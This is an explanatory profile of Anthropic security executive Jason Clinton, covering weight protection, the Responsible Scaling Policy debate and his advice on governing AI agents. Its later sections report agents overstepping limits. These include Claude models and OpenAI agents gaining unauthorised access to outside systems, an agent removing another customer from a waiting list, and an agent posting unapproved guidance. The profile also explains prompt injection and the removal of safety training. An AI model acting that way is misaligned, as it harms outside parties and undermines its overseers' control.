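# Jason Clinton's career in security engineering at Google and Anthropic

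## Who is Jason Clinton, and what did he do before Anthropic?

Jason Clinton is a security engineer and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. According to his speaker biography at SANS, a security training institute, he joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first security chief, after more than a decade at Google. Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets, formerly of Netflix, as security chief, and Clinton stayed on as deputy, The Stack reported. He still had that title in CyberCon's *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton* (2026), a programme listing for an Australian security conference in October 2026. Before he worked on AI, he built Linux clusters in Kansas City, volunteered for a free desktop project, and worked at Google on payments and then on the systems that compile Chrome.

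Several terms come up throughout his career. A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems, data and premises. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded attacker, often working for a state, who pursues one target over a long time. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so they are an obvious target for theft. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, so there is nothing to steal. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions.

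### Kansas City and GNOME

The earliest employer named in Clinton's biographies is Advanced Clustering Technologies, which assembled Beowulf clusters, groups of many ordinary computers networked to share one large calculation. According to the author note O'Reilly carries for his book, he used the programming language Ruby there every day for system administration and development.

That book is *Ruby Phrasebook* (2008), a pocket reference of short pieces of code for common tasks. By then Clinton had worked in the computer industry for more than a decade, so he must have started by about 1998. In 2025 he told a conference audience that he had been in technology for 25 years, which would put his start in 2000, but both figures are round. The security conference Black Hat (2024) listed "secure thin clients" last among his past work, and since the list otherwise runs backwards in time, that may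 have been his first job in the field. A thin client is a terminal that displays a session running on a central server and stores little itself, so someone who steals one doesn't get the data.

Clinton also ran the website and mailing list of the Kansas City Ruby Users Group, according to the publisher's site InformIT, and taught a community class on Linux at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. None of his published biographies mentions a degree.

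He volunteered for GNOME, a free desktop environment for Linux that provides the windows, menus and basic applications a user sees. He maintained GNOME Games, its bundle of small games. A maintainer decides which changes go into the software and when new versions come out.

He also made promotional videos for GNOME. In January 2011 he told the project's marketing list that he had finished four of the 14 planned for Friends of GNOME, its fundraising programme. In *4/14 Friends of GNOME videos finished and posted*, Clinton (2011) explained that he had halved the bandwidth the files needed at nearly the same quality. He had encoded them in two free formats, WebM and Theora, and ruled out the more common H.264 because the project could not pay for the streaming licences. The message also covered bitrates, how a web page should fall back from one format to the other, and where volunteers could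 add subtitles. He offered to change the website himself to show the videos if nobody else would.

Six weeks later he was working alone on films for the launch of GNOME 3, a redesign of the whole desktop. In *Re: GNOME 3 videos* (2011) he wrote that he had asked for help several times over a year and a half and had received only some help with music, although he had posted complete instructions. The designers kept changing the interface, which made existing footage out of date. He had set aside his free time from 11 to 20 March for filming and did not know how many videos he would finish. The Linux company Red Hat had asked the project not to put the videos on its servers because it feared the traffic on launch day, so he leaned towards YouTube. He wrote that Google supported GNOME and was promoting the WebM video format.

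### Coupons and payments

In that message, Clinton still referred to Google as "they". No biography gives the date he joined, but "more than a decade" before April 2023 means early 2013 at the latest, so he probably started in 2011 or 2012.

The order of his jobs at Google is less clear. Black Hat's list, read backwards, goes from digital coupons to Android Pay, then ChromeOS, then Chrome. Clinton's own profile on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the username jasondclinton, seems to put ChromeOS before Android Pay and omits the coupons. Neither source includes dates.

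When a shop accepts a digital coupon, it lowers the price and the manufacturer reimburses it for the discount. Security work protects manufacturers from people who copy coupons, redeem them twice or claim for sales that never happened. It also protects shoppers, because a system that tailors offers to each customer has to know what the customer buys. Google sold a digital coupon product called Zavers, which it acquired with the Kansas City startup Zave Networks in September 2011. In Silicon Prairie News' *Google introduces Zavers by Google, a product born in Kansas City*, a Google director gives the example of dog owners who no longer receive coupons for cat food. Clinton shares a home town with Zave, but that is not enough to connect him with the acquisition, since his biographies mention neither Zave nor Zavers and do not specify that he did his coupon work at Google.

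Clinton calls himself a former "payments security engineer" on Android Pay, the name Google used from 2015 to 2018 for its phone payment system. The card number is what most needs protecting in such a system, so Android Pay gave the shop's terminal a substitute number. A criminal who broke into the shop's records would not get the real one. Engineers on a system like this also have to stop thieves from loading stolen cards onto their own phones. Clinton does not say which of these problems he handled.

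### From source code to signed release

In the order Black Hat gives, Clinton next worked on build integrity for ChromeOS, the operating system of Google's Chromebook laptops. Build integrity means making sure that a company ships exactly the software its engineers wrote and approved. Chromebooks install updates automatically, so an attacker who got code into one update would reach all of them.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and ChromeOS, publicly lists the engineers, called "owners", who approve changes to a given piece of code. Clinton is the first of three owners listed for mosys, a tool in the ChromeOS platform code, and the only owner listed for test_analyzer, a tool in the ChromeOS infrastructure code. These lists confirm that he worked on ChromeOS as an engineer, but they contain little about the integrity work itself.

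Google's documentation of the same problem for the Chrome browser is much better. Mukherjee (2021), in *The Chromium Chronicle #23*, described the checks that Google had added to Chrome's build system. Put together with the ordinary steps of releasing software, the path runs roughly as follows:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and a colleague reviews it before it enters the shared repository.
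2. A server in LUCI, the system that builds Chrome, fetches the source and the outside libraries that Chrome depends on, and compiles them into a binary, the file that a computer can run.
3. The build system writes a manifest. It records the sources, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of each file that came out. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The system then signs the manifest digitally.
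4. A policy engine checks the manifest against a set of minimum requirements. This happens before Google signs the software.
5. Google signs the binary with its own key and sends it out. Users' computers accept the update because the signature is genuine.

An attacker could try to slip malicious code in at step 1, but in an open-source project anybody can read the source, and every change has a name attached. The later steps are more attractive because compiled code is very hard for a person to read and few people look at it. Google signs whatever is in the binary at step 5, so users cannot tell the tampered program from the real one. By breaking into one company, the attacker can reach the computers of all its customers.

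Two well-known attacks worked this way. Google's open-source security team told SecurityWeek that the SolarWinds hackers attacked step 2 by taking control of a build server and injecting malicious files into the build platform. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the Codecov case, attackers bypassed the trusted build servers and uploaded their own files.

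The manifest protects against the Codecov method. The policy engine rejects any file that did not come out of the build system, because that file has no valid manifest. Swapping the binary after the build also fails, because the new file has a different hash and the attacker cannot correct the hash in the manifest without breaking the manifest's signature. SLSA, a public standard for this kind of protection, compares the two safeguards to a factory stamp and a tamper-evident seal.

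Google's team held that proof of origin, which engineers call provenance, could have prevented both attacks. The SolarWinds case is harder, because an attacker who controls the build server can alter the program before the server computes the hash. If the attacker can also reach the signing key, the result is a valid manifest for a malicious file. Provenance is therefore only as reliable as the machines that produce it are secure. Mukherjee's requirements account for this with separate rules for the source, the build process, the provenance and the final policy.

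Chromium lists Clinton and Mukherjee as two of the three owners of the provenance code in LUCI. Clinton also reviewed Mukherjee's change *Publish provenance package to cipd*, which gave developers a command-line tool for attaching provenance data to the files they built and, later, for verifying it. He was therefore one of the engineers who approved this code, but that does not show that he designed the system, and Mukherjee's article does not name him.

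### Chrome Infrastructure Security

Clinton's last job at Google was leading the Chrome Infrastructure Security team as a staff software engineer, a senior technical grade. The team protected the repositories, build servers and release systems used to produce the browser. His Hacker News profile describes its task as defence against advanced persistent threats (APTs), and the biography he supplied when he stood for the board of a standards body, OASIS (2025), uses much the same wording. Chrome's users had the most to lose from a failure. An intelligence service that wants to read a dissident's messages could attack either the dissident's laptop or the company that supplies its software updates.

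Mukherjee presents the build checks mainly as a defence against insider risk, the danger from people or compromised accounts that already have legitimate access. In practice, foreign spies pose nearly the same problem, because a patient attacker rarely needs to break the build system from outside if they can steal one employee's password and pass as that employee. Google's stated aim was that no single person should be able to compromise a build without detection. This rule works equally well against a dishonest engineer and a spy using an honest engineer's account.

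Clinton has described the same reasoning, though without mentioning Google. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) told technology managers that an insider-risk programme covers the compromise of both devices and people. The defenders picture their infrastructure as an onion, with the attacker working inwards from the outer layer to whatever is most valuable at the centre. He added that employees start with no permissions and gain more as colleagues come to trust them, so a long-serving employee's account is worth more to a thief than a new employee's.

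He was blunt about code review, the weakest step on the path. He said the industry treats it as the gold standard for stopping a single rogue employee, but he put review by humans at "maybe 25% effective", because reviewers tend to click approve when a change is too complicated for them. The figure is a guess from his experience as an engineer, and he cited no measurement. Review matters for build integrity because the later checks all start from the approved source. If a reviewer approves a malicious change at step 1, the build server will compile it faithfully, the manifest will be accurate, and Google will sign the result.

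## What did his job as Anthropic's security chief involve, and how has it changed?

Clinton took charge of almost all security at Anthropic. *Jason Clinton*, a biography on the website of the Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, lists his responsibilities as detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. That meant watching the company's systems for intruders, showing customers that it followed recognised security rules, guarding the offices, building protections into its software, and managing employees' laptops and accounts.

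When VentureBeat interviewed Clinton in late 2023, Anthropic had about 300 employees, and he was one of only three senior leaders who reported directly to CEO Dario Amodei. At many companies the security chief reports to a head of technology, who may have to choose between a security fix and a product deadline. Clinton could take such conflicts directly to Amodei. VentureBeat also reported that he had spent 11 years at Google, which suggests that he started there in 2012.

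Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, recalled that the security team once consisted of only him and Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, both part-time. By February 2024, according to Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), the team had grown to a few dozen people under Clinton and was due to double soon. Ladish had left the company by then, and some of that growth may have come before Clinton arrived. Clinton told VentureBeat that he could not hire AI security experts because none existed, so he looked for the best security engineers who were willing to learn quickly. Ladish also credited him with running a reading group to train security engineers for this work.

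### Why the weights came first

Clinton told VentureBeat that he spent nearly half his time thinking about how to protect a single file, about a terabyte in size, that contained Claude's model weights. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, had pointed out that a model's weights combine everything expensive that goes into it: the computing power, the collected data and the improvements to the algorithms. A thief would get all of this for a tiny fraction of the cost.

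Clinton gave non-proliferation as the main reason for Anthropic's security work, though he said people assumed the company was guarding its intellectual property. Anthropic was more worried about what criminals, terrorists or a hostile state might do with a very capable model than about losing a trade secret.

Theft matters so much because a developer's safeguards work only while it controls the model. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse a request and can ban a user who keeps trying, but someone with the weights can retrain the model and use it without an account. Ladish and his research group tested this on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and removed its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

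Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published three months after Clinton joined, makes recommendations for the whole industry. The post is unsigned, but its methods are close to those he had worked with at Google. The main one is two-party control. Nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems, and an engineer who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Google's rule that no single person should be able to compromise a build of Chrome is based on the same idea.

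Anthropic also recommended SLSA, a standard for proving where software came from, arguing that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software. But while provenance shows whether someone has changed a file, it doesn't stop anyone from copying it, so most of the protection for model weights has to come from limiting who can access them.

Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a list of planned controls from October 2024. Employees would need a hardware security key, a written justification and a colleague's approval to access the model weights. The company also planned to use fake weights as decoys and to sweep its offices for listening devices, so the list involved nearly every part of Clinton's job.

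### The case for open models

Some of the people VentureBeat quoted disagreed that weights need this much protection. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton argued in a policy brief that open models spread market power, speed up innovation and make AI easier to scrutinise. They thought open models should be judged by how much risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies, and they found little evidence of how much that is. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said that security usually comes from openness because anyone can inspect the system. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it was too late because good weights were already public and people knew how to train more.

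Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that open-weight models differ from ordinary open-source software in who is likely to be harmed. A flaw in an open operating system mostly hurts the people who chose to install it, while the likely victims of open weights are other people, such as the targets of a deepfake scam.

Clinton conceded that the open-source models of 2023 "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about", and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first. This is consistent with his worry about theft, which was about future models. Falcon's point is right about weights that are already public, but it doesn't apply to a model that only its developer holds. Open-weight models do limit what secrecy can achieve, however. According to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade publication's account of a keynote Clinton gave in June 2026, Anthropic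 estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by only 7 to 10 months in advanced cybersecurity skills. If that's right, guarding the weights delays wider access to those skills by only months.

### Security as a public commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties its safeguards, including security, to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

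This changed the stakes of Clinton's job. Executives at most companies can choose to accept the risk of weak security, but Anthropic had publicly promised to hold back a model if its weights weren't protected well enough, and outsiders could compare that promise with the company's actions.

The promise first took full effect with Claude Opus 4. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards to the model (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The deployment half of ASL-3 uses classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information, to guard against misuse by people who talk to the model. The ASL-3 Security Standard deals with theft of the model's weights.

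Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls under the standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-party authorisation for access to the weights and a rule that only approved software could run on employees' machines. The company also limited how much data could leave the systems where it kept the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit slows any attempt to copy them out and gives defenders more time to notice.

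The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against "most attackers", defined as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten groups with resources comparable to a state's, as well as states that single out Anthropic.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It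 thought that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, were more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much.

The reasoning is plausible for that danger, but it fits poorly with the non-proliferation argument Clinton made in 2023, because a single theft by an insider could give the weights to the people he was worried about.

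### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so copies of Claude's weights sit on machines that belong to other companies. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, built the case from the policy's wording:

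1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon and Google offered Claude from many of their data centres, and Microsoft had just announced that it would do the same. The breadth of the service suggested that the weights were in ordinary data centres without exceptional precautions.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its own staff to take the weights, Anthropic could do little to prevent it, because the company that owns the building also controls access to the machines.
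4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against corporate espionage teams at its own hosts.

He read the exception for "insiders" as covering people who work for Anthropic, which would leave out a cloud provider's staff. He didn't think the exception for about ten highly capable groups applied either, since an attack of this kind wouldn't need state backing or a newly discovered software flaw.

Habryka did not expect such a theft. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He wanted to know whether Anthropic meant what it wrote in the RSP.

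Clinton created an account on the site to answer. He thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable and wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even if its own executives wanted to, and agreed that, if so, Anthropic would be in compliance.

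Clinton answered by email, and only Habryka's summary is public. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some remarks off the record. The reply is consistent with the public comment, because Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a host's own executives. But it is a narrower assurance than Habryka had asked for.

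Another Anthropic employee, apparently Holden Karnofsky, defended the same position at more length. He wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, and that it was natural to call people with authorised access "insiders" even if they worked for a partner. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft. At this level of capability, he himself was concerned about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups.

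Habryka answered that the definition covered access to "systems that process model weights". He estimated that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he was not sure why the policy used the broader phrase. His reading makes the excluded group much smaller, but it also weakens the defence, because a data-centre executive without authorised access to the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider. The promise about corporate espionage would then apply again. Neither man persuaded the other, though Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

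The wording supports Habryka's reading better than Karnofsky's. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers, and when Anthropic explained the May change, it wrote about the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Neither passage suggests that the company meant Amazon's or Google's staff. Karnofsky makes a good argument about the danger, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face prosecution and lose the trust its business depends on. Clinton kept the technical details private, so it remains unknown whether a provider could take the weights.

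### Confidential computing and the current policy

Confidential computing is the most direct technical answer to Habryka's worry. It uses hardware to protect data and code while they are in use, even from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts its memory and can send the data's owner a signed statement of which software it is running. The owner checks this statement before releasing the key that unlocks the data. A developer could then run a model in somebody else's building without having to trust everyone who works there, provided the hardware has no flaws.

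Converge Digest reported that Clinton argued in his keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 that developers of frontier models need confidential computing hardware to protect their weights across many kinds of data centre. He described confidential computing as having grown from a privacy technology into a foundation of AI security. Converge Digest did not report how much of Claude already runs this way. Habryka had noted that an earlier Anthropic paper on the subject recommended measures that were not standard practice in data centres.

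Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The company still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For more capable models, it now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and it no longer promises to meet those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

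The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry is clearest in security. RAND grades protection on a scale from 1 to 5, and Ladish guessed in 2024 that most AI companies were between 2 and 3. Level 4 should stop most moderately resourced attacks by states, and level 5 is meant for attacks that the most capable states make a priority. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and closely monitor its internal AI development, but it doesn't promise to reach a particular level.

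In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, concluded that the company had retained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. That goes a little far, since Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet show that the risk is contained. But he is right that the detailed security goals are now targets rather than commitments. They appear in a separate roadmap, where Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

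The rewrite also didn't settle the argument with Habryka. Version 3.4 discusses "malicious employees and other insiders" but doesn't specify whether they include a cloud provider's staff. Anthropic suggests that, for very advanced AI, companies bound by a credible safety regime don't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, which is close to Karnofsky's view.

In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its roadmap because it was building more of its own. At its own sites it would not have to rely on another company's executives, but it would have to guard the buildings itself. The target date for most of this work is 1 July 2027.

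### A new security chief

Vitaly Gudanets had replaced Clinton as CISO by the time Clinton answered Habryka. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* doesn't date the change, but it mentions a board appointment made in May 2025, and Habryka calls Clinton the deputy CISO in his post. Gudanets therefore took over between May and about November 2025.

Gudanets had been CISO of Netflix for nearly four years. Before that, he spent more than a decade at Google, where he became vice president of security engineering. He held a more senior position there than Clinton, who led a single team, and Anthropic was hiring widely for its security team when Gudanets arrived. That may explain the appointment, but the company has not publicly given a reason.

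Anthropic also hasn't explained how the two men divide the work. Clinton's speaker biographies in 2026 still list his old responsibilities, from physical security to IT, and Foresight Institute described him as having joined as CISO without mentioning the change. These texts were probably written for the earlier job, so they are weak evidence of what he does now. He does speak for Anthropic on security at conferences.

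The security team has become much more influential within Anthropic. In April 2026 it led a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features until they had met set targets. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

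Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described that effort. It also attributed incidents disclosed that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing, partly to "a failure of operational security". It did not name Clinton or assign him any responsibility.

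## What does he advise companies that deploy AI agents?

Clinton advises companies to treat an AI agent much like an employee, giving it only the access its job needs, watching what it does, and being ready to stop it within minutes. He argued for this in his 2025 talk in Las Vegas and turned it into a review procedure in a July 2026 essay. Government security agencies recommend many of the same safeguards but would trust agents with less.

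### Agents as insiders

The simplest agent Clinton described in Las Vegas reads something and answers yes or no, so the company knows exactly what the agent can do. An agent with memory and many tools works out its own approach to a task, which makes it much harder to predict. It also needs more access. An agent that makes slides may need a virtual desktop, then a web browser, and then a Microsoft or Google account like a person's.

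Clinton concluded that companies should extend their insider-risk programmes to agents. He had already pointed to one limit of comparing agents to employees in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025), where he imagined an agent hacking its own company's code-testing system while doing a task. "In an old world, that's a punishable offense," he said, and asked who would be responsible if an agent did it after running for weeks. A company can't rely on the threat of dismissal or prosecution to deter an agent, so it depends more on limiting the agent's access and monitoring its actions.

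In Las Vegas, Clinton said companies were deploying agents so quickly that security teams wouldn't have time to build complete preventive defences, so detection and response were more likely to succeed. He thought this might revive user and entity behaviour analytics, in which software learns what an account normally does and raises an alarm when the account does something else. Companies had tried the technique about five years earlier and found that it raised too many false alarms. Clinton didn't explain how they would avoid the same problem with agents.

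He also wanted AI models to take over checks that people do badly, such as code review. He had guessed that human reviewers were 25% effective, and said a model that could stop half of the bugs would be an obvious improvement.

### Four questions

Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, addressed security chiefs whose boards want agents quickly. If they refuse, he argued, employees will connect agents to company systems anyway, and the security team will be unable to see them or switch them off. If they approve everything without controls, they will have incidents. He therefore wants them to limit the risk and accept what remains deliberately. Anthropic's reviewers ask four questions about each proposed agent:

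1. **What untrusted content does it read?** This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or web pages. An attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow, a technique called prompt injection.
2. **What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?** An agent that can change files or run code is more dangerous than one that can only read. Each action also happens under some identity, and the company needs to know whose.
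3. **How much damage could it do if it went wrong?** Clinton multiplies scope by severity. The scope might be one file or the whole organisation, and the severity might range from an annoyance to a serious incident.
4. **What can the security team observe?** The team should be able to tell the agent's actions from the user's, and records of both should reach the system it uses for investigations.

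Once a company understands the risk, Clinton advises it to follow the principle of least agency by giving the agent the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Anthropic normally starts with a small group of users, watches the results and then expands access. Clinton also warns against using elaborate prompts as security controls, because developers will drop the prompts once smarter models no longer need them.

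He also thinks companies should respond to incidents in minutes. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm he cited, found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

### Whose account does the agent use?

Clinton places agents on a spectrum according to whose identity they use. At one end, an agent uses a service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software and has only the permissions needed for its one job. At the other end, an agent uses an employee's own credentials while the employee sits at the keyboard. In Anthropic's webinar *Secure the Advantage* on 12 May 2026, he said company policy should make employees responsible for whatever an agent does with their credentials.

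Accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses an employee's identity in systems the employee isn't watching. If the agent deletes a customer's records, the log may show the employee's name even though the employee knew nothing about it.

According to the webinar, Anthropic uses a rule to avoid this problem with code. If a person writes a change, an agent can review it, and in many cases that is enough. If several engineers ask Claude for a change together, Anthropic records Claude as the author and a human has to review it.

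Clinton's view of service accounts seems to have shifted. In Las Vegas he said that narrow accounts no longer made much sense as models became smarter, but in the essay his example of a safe agent uses one. The two positions are compatible if he sees the narrow account only as a starting point, and he does advise companies to practise on low-risk agents before they approve ones that hold their own accounts and work for days.

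### The incident-response agent

That example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers when something breaks at two in the morning. It could read the logs of Anthropic's production systems, open a channel on the messaging service Slack and run the response there, and draft a report afterwards. Clinton answered the four questions as follows:

| Question | His answer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. The logs and Slack are internal, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account. |
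| Actions and identity | It reads widely but writes only new documents and Slack messages, under a service account. |
| Possible damage | At worst, mildly sensitive log lines appear in a channel that is already restricted. |
| Observability | The security team's central system records every action, so anything unexpected would show up in minutes. |

The first answer is doubtful by Clinton's own definition. Logs often contain text from outside, such as the address a visitor requested or the input that caused an error, and an attacker could put instructions there. He writes that the logs contain no personal information, but he doesn't say whether Anthropic also keeps out text written by outsiders.

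In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent to a newer Claude model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked a coding agent over Slack to write a fix. A human reviewed the fix before release. Clinton concluded that companies should limit what an agent can access and do instead of relying on what they believe the current model can't do, and that such limits work even when an agent behaves unpredictably.

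The controls held, but the second answer was incomplete, because permission to send Slack messages also let the agent indirectly use any other agent that would respond to them. The last safeguard was human code review, which Clinton rates poorly.

An agent's message can also do harm when people act on it. SC Media described an incident at Meta in March 2026 in which an AI agent posted technical guidance on an internal engineering forum without approval. An engineer followed the advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Clinton's worst case for his own agent was a leak of log lines, and he didn't consider that sleepy engineers might act on its bad advice.

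### Standards for non-human identities

Clinton's advice depends on telling agents from people, and he has argued that the industry lacks common rules for this. In his 2025 candidate statement for the OASIS board, he wrote that existing standards "cannot adequately handle non-human identities", meaning accounts that belong to software. He called for standards for AI agents, for auditing work done by AI, and for using AI to review code and infrastructure.

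A company may buy its login system, its security monitoring and its agents from three different suppliers. Unless all three mark an agent's actions in a compatible way, the security team may see only an employee's account doing something odd. In the webinar, Clinton said some login providers were starting to work on agent identity, which detection teams could use to decide how to respond.

He won the seat for a two-year term, through 2027 (Janssen, *Announcing the Results of the 2025 OASIS Board Elections*, 2025). He also sat on the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within OASIS, according to OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025). Neither announcement names a standard he has worked on.

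### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Clinton writes for a company that sells agents, and his essay reflects that. He lists seven requirements for any agent and, after each one, describes how Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, meets it. He then suggests that readers ask their other suppliers about the same seven requirements.

He admits some weaknesses. The essay mentions that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet cover Cowork, and in the webinar he said Anthropic's own service was "not quite there yet" in matching the security assurances of the big cloud providers. CyberScoop reported that DTEX, an insider-risk company, had found that a common way of using Cowork gave near-total access to the system.

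Surveys by other companies support his view that agents are already an insider risk. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that 95% of 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, though that figure includes trivial incidents. On average, respondents attributed most insider incidents to people (43% to careless people and 29% to malicious ones) and 28% to AI.

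Most companies can't respond as fast as Clinton wants. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, another security company. Mascellino (2026) reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that only 32% could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Almost all were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have excessive access, but only a third limited agents to the access they needed. Trellix and Cequence both have products to sell, but these results suggest that his advice addresses a real weakness.

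The incidents of 2026 also reveal a gap in his third question. Pogorelec wrote that in June an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal. In July, agents broke out of a controlled test and into Hugging Face's production systems. Schuett (2026) identified this as an accidental intrusion by OpenAI and used it to argue for the insider view in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described a case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted, and couldn't undo the removal.

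In all three cases the agent affected somebody outside the organisation or household using it. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were ordinary intruders. Clinton measures scope from one file up to the whole organisation, which leaves out harm to anyone outside it. The waiting-list case also casts doubt on his claim that agent-specific risk is "near zero" when an agent reads nothing untrusted. The agency attributed that incident to the way the agent pursued its goal, not to an attacker.

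### Where others disagree

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends minimal permissions, gradual rollout and constant monitoring, as Clinton does. But it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while Clinton expects companies to move on to much more autonomous agents.

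The agencies are also less confident that methods designed for people will work on agents. If an attacker takes over a trusted agent, the logs may look legitimate, delaying detection, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on it. The agencies would let agents delegate work only with approval, a time limit and a record of who granted the authority. At Anthropic, the unplanned request to the coding agent became regular practice, with people watching.

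Clinton responds to caution in general by saying that "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever". That doesn't answer the agencies, which don't ask for zero risk. But his position and theirs may be getting closer. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, which is close to Anthropic's own approach.

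Other researchers question the comparison with employees. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave managers documents containing errors and said that the author was an AI tool, a human called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that the overall differences were mostly not statistically significant. But among managers whose companies already had "AI employees", those checking Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less closely than those checking the unnamed tool's, and shifted responsibility for errors from themselves to the AI.

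*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) instead recommends managing agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and humans responsible for oversight.

Clinton's advice is closer to Fuller's. He wants companies to govern agents as they govern people, but he insists that a human with the proper authority must accept each risk. He has called agents "virtual employees" and a "virtual coworker", and the experiment is a warning that a company adopting those names without his controls may watch its agents less closely.

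## Which forecasts has he made, and how have they fared?

Clinton's forecasts have been better on the direction of change than on its timing. In 2024 he told companies to prepare for agents, which have since become a major security problem. In 2023 he expected everyone to be patching software daily within two years, but that didn't happen. His most serious forecast is that anyone will be able to download a model with advanced hacking skills by early 2027.

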